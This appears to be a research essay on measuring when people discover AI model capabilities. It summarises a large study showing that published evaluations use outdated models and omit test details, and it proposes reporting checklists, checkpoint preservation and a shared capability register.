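Developers can measure discovery much more easily than outside researchers can. They have the old weights, the usage logs and the dates when staff first saw each capability. With the logs, they could count how many people tried a task before someone succeeded. But they have reasons not to publish this information, including users' privacy and its value to competitors.

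The little direct evidence available suggests that developers hold back a lot of data. According to Hugo Bowne-Anderson's unofficial notes on Epoch AI, Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch's capability index, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Some people apparently knew GPT-4's chess rating before anyone published it. Disclosure in general may also be getting worse. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, has fallen from 58 to 40, according to the 2026 AI Index (cited in Gringras and Salahshoor).

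Outsiders are not much better at publishing failures, as the Erdős problems showed, and journals have no common place to put them.

### What 18,574 papers left out

Thousands of academic papers test AI models, but most record too little to substitute for the missing data, as Gringras and Salahshoor's *Frontier Lag* shows. The study searched OpenAlex, a catalog of scholarly work, for papers about language models dated from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 candidate records. An AI model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, read the titles and abstracts and selected 18,574 papers that tested a named model on an applied task, in fields such as medicine, law and coding.

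Gringras and Salahshoor then compared the best model in each paper with the best one available at the time of the test. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks by fitting the S-shaped curve from Ho and colleagues' paper. Epoch AI arbitrarily sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. According to Epoch AI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched, so 10.45 points would be about a fourfold difference in time horizon. The effect on a single test depends on the test's slope. Given the slopes in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, 10.45 more points would raise a model's score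 from 50% to about 70% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and from 50% to about 90% on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

The gap widened by 4.07 points a year. An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts also stated their conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. In fields where readers would expect a comparison with people, 8.9% of papers had a gap of at least 12 points, used weak elicitation or didn't report it, and drew a general conclusion about AI without a human comparison.

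For a history of discovery, the missing details are a bigger problem than the age of the models. Gringras and Salahshoor could extract the full text of 4,766 papers, and these are the shares that reported each detail:

| Detail | Share of the papers to which it applies |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on | 21.2% (111 of 524) |
| Date of the test | 18.4% (877 of 4,757) |
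| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every applicable setting | 1.2% (36 of 3,052) |

If the last rate held for all 18,574 papers, only about 220 would describe the full set-up, and some of those would lack a date. There was no clear sign that more papers were giving the date than before.

Missing test dates make the study's main estimate, a median gap of 10.45 points, less reliable. Where a paper gave no date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median was 3.52. Those papers aren't typical, since 28% of medical papers gave a date but only 5% of coding papers did. It is therefore fairly certain that the typical paper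 tests a model behind the frontier, but the 10.45-point estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

Many papers also call the model just "ChatGPT", without giving a version. The main analysis treats this as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Guessing the version from the date instead lowers the median to 9.01.

Gringras and Salahshoor list other limits. They didn't rerun any tests, so they don't know whether a newer model or better elicitation would have changed a paper's conclusion. Their search found roughly 60% of the eligible papers in two subject areas they checked, and the full texts overrepresent medicine and education. ECI is a general scale that can underrate specialized models. Two human coders agreed less often than planned on which model was a paper's main one. The protocol required the researchers to stop and fix this, but they carried on because of a mistake in how they ran the check.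 They later switched to a mechanical rule for choosing the model.

One plausible suspicion found no support. Papers with negative conclusions did not test models that were further behind than papers with positive ones.

### Why the gaps can't be filled later

To calculate a discovery lag, a researcher needs to know which model produced the result. "ChatGPT" in a 2026 paper could mean a model from 2023 or one from 2025, so the lag could be wrong by two years. If the paper names the exact version, researchers can calculate the time from the model's release to the paper's publication. But without the test date, they can't separate the time people took to find the ability from the time they took to publish it. For example, if a paper published on June 1, 2026 reports a success with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, the success could have come at any point in the preceding 298 days.

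Elicitation gains are also hard to attribute when papers omit test settings. Suppose a paper reports 60% for a reasoning model without stating whether reasoning was on, and a later tester gets 75% with reasoning on and a new prompt. If reasoning was off in the first test, the whole gain might come from turning on a setting that has been available since launch. If it was on, the gain came from the new prompt. The tester can find out by running the old prompt with reasoning on and off, but only while the model is available.

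Gringras and Salahshoor ran into this problem when they tried to show how settings affect scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. They divided the drop in score between a strong set-up and a weak one into nine steps. Published results there covered only three of the steps, and each of those comparisons also changed the model. They had to estimate the other six from the closest results they could find, and they believe no other benchmark has more complete public data.

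ECI can't supply the missing data. For each model and benchmark, it uses the highest score across different settings, so it doesn't show how much a better test improved on the first one. Epoch AI also refits the whole scale as new data arrive, which can move a model's score slightly even if nobody has retested it.

### What would help, and at what cost

Studying open-weight models is the easiest remedy, because researchers can save the exact weights, fine-tune them and run them for as long as they like. But they have to pay for the hardware, and the results may not apply to closed models.

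For closed models, the weights often still exist. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called this more than other labs had done, but noted that somebody still has to find a practical way to give people access. Anthropic explains that the cost and complexity of serving models rise roughly in proportion to their number. It has made one exception by keeping Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after its retirement, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*.

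Researchers don't need continuous access, though. A developer could bring back an old checkpoint for one week each quarter, about 8% of the year, which would be enough to retest a few models. This would use far less hardware than permanent service, although engineers would still have to keep the old software working.

Checking that a model hasn't changed is cheap by comparison. Chauvin and colleagues put the cost of hourly checks at $0.14 a year per endpoint. However, their method works only on endpoints that report probabilities, which made up 23% of those they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the output text. It uses prompts for which two possible replies are almost equally likely, so even a small change in the model can alter how often each reply appears.

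Reporting checklists add little work for authors. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI, under which journals would reject a paper without review if it left out the exact model version, the scope of its capability claim or, where relevant, whether reasoning was on. They estimate that reporting these details takes about two sentences. This rule doesn't require the test date. The checklist's separate specification has a different rule that requires the version and the date, and they say they have not yet reconciled the two. For measuring discovery, the date is more useful than the scope of the claim, because readers can usually judge the scope themselves but can't recover a missing date.

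A checklist will probably improve the reporting of some details more than others. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a review of 159 medical studies in leading journals, of which 96.9% reported the model version but only 50.9% reported the date of the queries and 49.1% the exact prompt. Checklists for papers also miss findings that first appear on social media, as the GPT-3 web pages and the chess result did.

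A shared register of AI capabilities could include failures. The CVE register of software flaws is a good example to follow, because each entry identifies the affected versions and has a number that anyone can cite. If the AI register received 1,000 findings a year and an editor spent an hour on each, the work would take a little over half of one full-time post. The hour is a guess, and disputes over whether two findings are the same could take much longer. Editors would also have to delay entries about dangerous abilities. Getting people to submit failures would be harder, because they get no credit for them. A funder could make submitting them a condition of paying for model access.

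### The minimum record

A useful entry needs at least these fields:

| Field | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, with a file hash for open weights | The result may belong to another checkpoint |
| Dates of preview and public release, and who had access | The lag has no clear start |
| Dates of the first success and first public record | Search time and reporting delay get mixed up |
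| Task and rule for success, with the date someone fixed them | People may count a different or easier task |
| Prompt, scaffold, tools, reasoning mode and other settings | Nobody can repeat the test or calculate a gain |
| Token budget | Extra computation looks like a better method |
| Attempts, successes and methods that failed | A lucky run looks like a reliable ability |
| Human help | The person may have done the hard part |
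| Earlier result on the same task, if any | The gain has no baseline |
| Replications, independent rediscoveries and corrections | Errors stay in, and estimates of what is left don't work |

None of this is hard to record on the day of the test. An estimate of search effort would also help, but it is better as an optional field because outsiders often can't provide one.

### Are old models worth measuring?

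One could argue that nobody needs these data because models are replaced so quickly. By the time researchers have followed a model for two years, most users will have moved to one that does everything the old one did and more. A newly found trick for Claude Opus 4 has little practical value now that the public can't use the model.

This is a good argument against retesting every old model. It also means that the developer of a closed model mainly needs to know how much people discover while the model is available. If the developer withdraws it after 14 months, the public cannot use an ability that would have taken 20 months to find.

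The argument is weaker for stolen weights and for open weights, which nobody can withdraw, because people can keep searching them for years with better tools. Old models also stay in use for a long time. GPT-4o was the most common main model in the early-2026 papers that Gringras and Salahshoor found, nearly two years after its release.

Old models are also the only source of long follow-up. A developer choosing a safety margin for next year's model can't wait two years to see what people find in it, so they have to rely on what happened with earlier models. The pattern may not carry over, since newer models have more users and different training. But properly tracking a handful of checkpoints for two years would show whether late discoveries are common enough to plan for.
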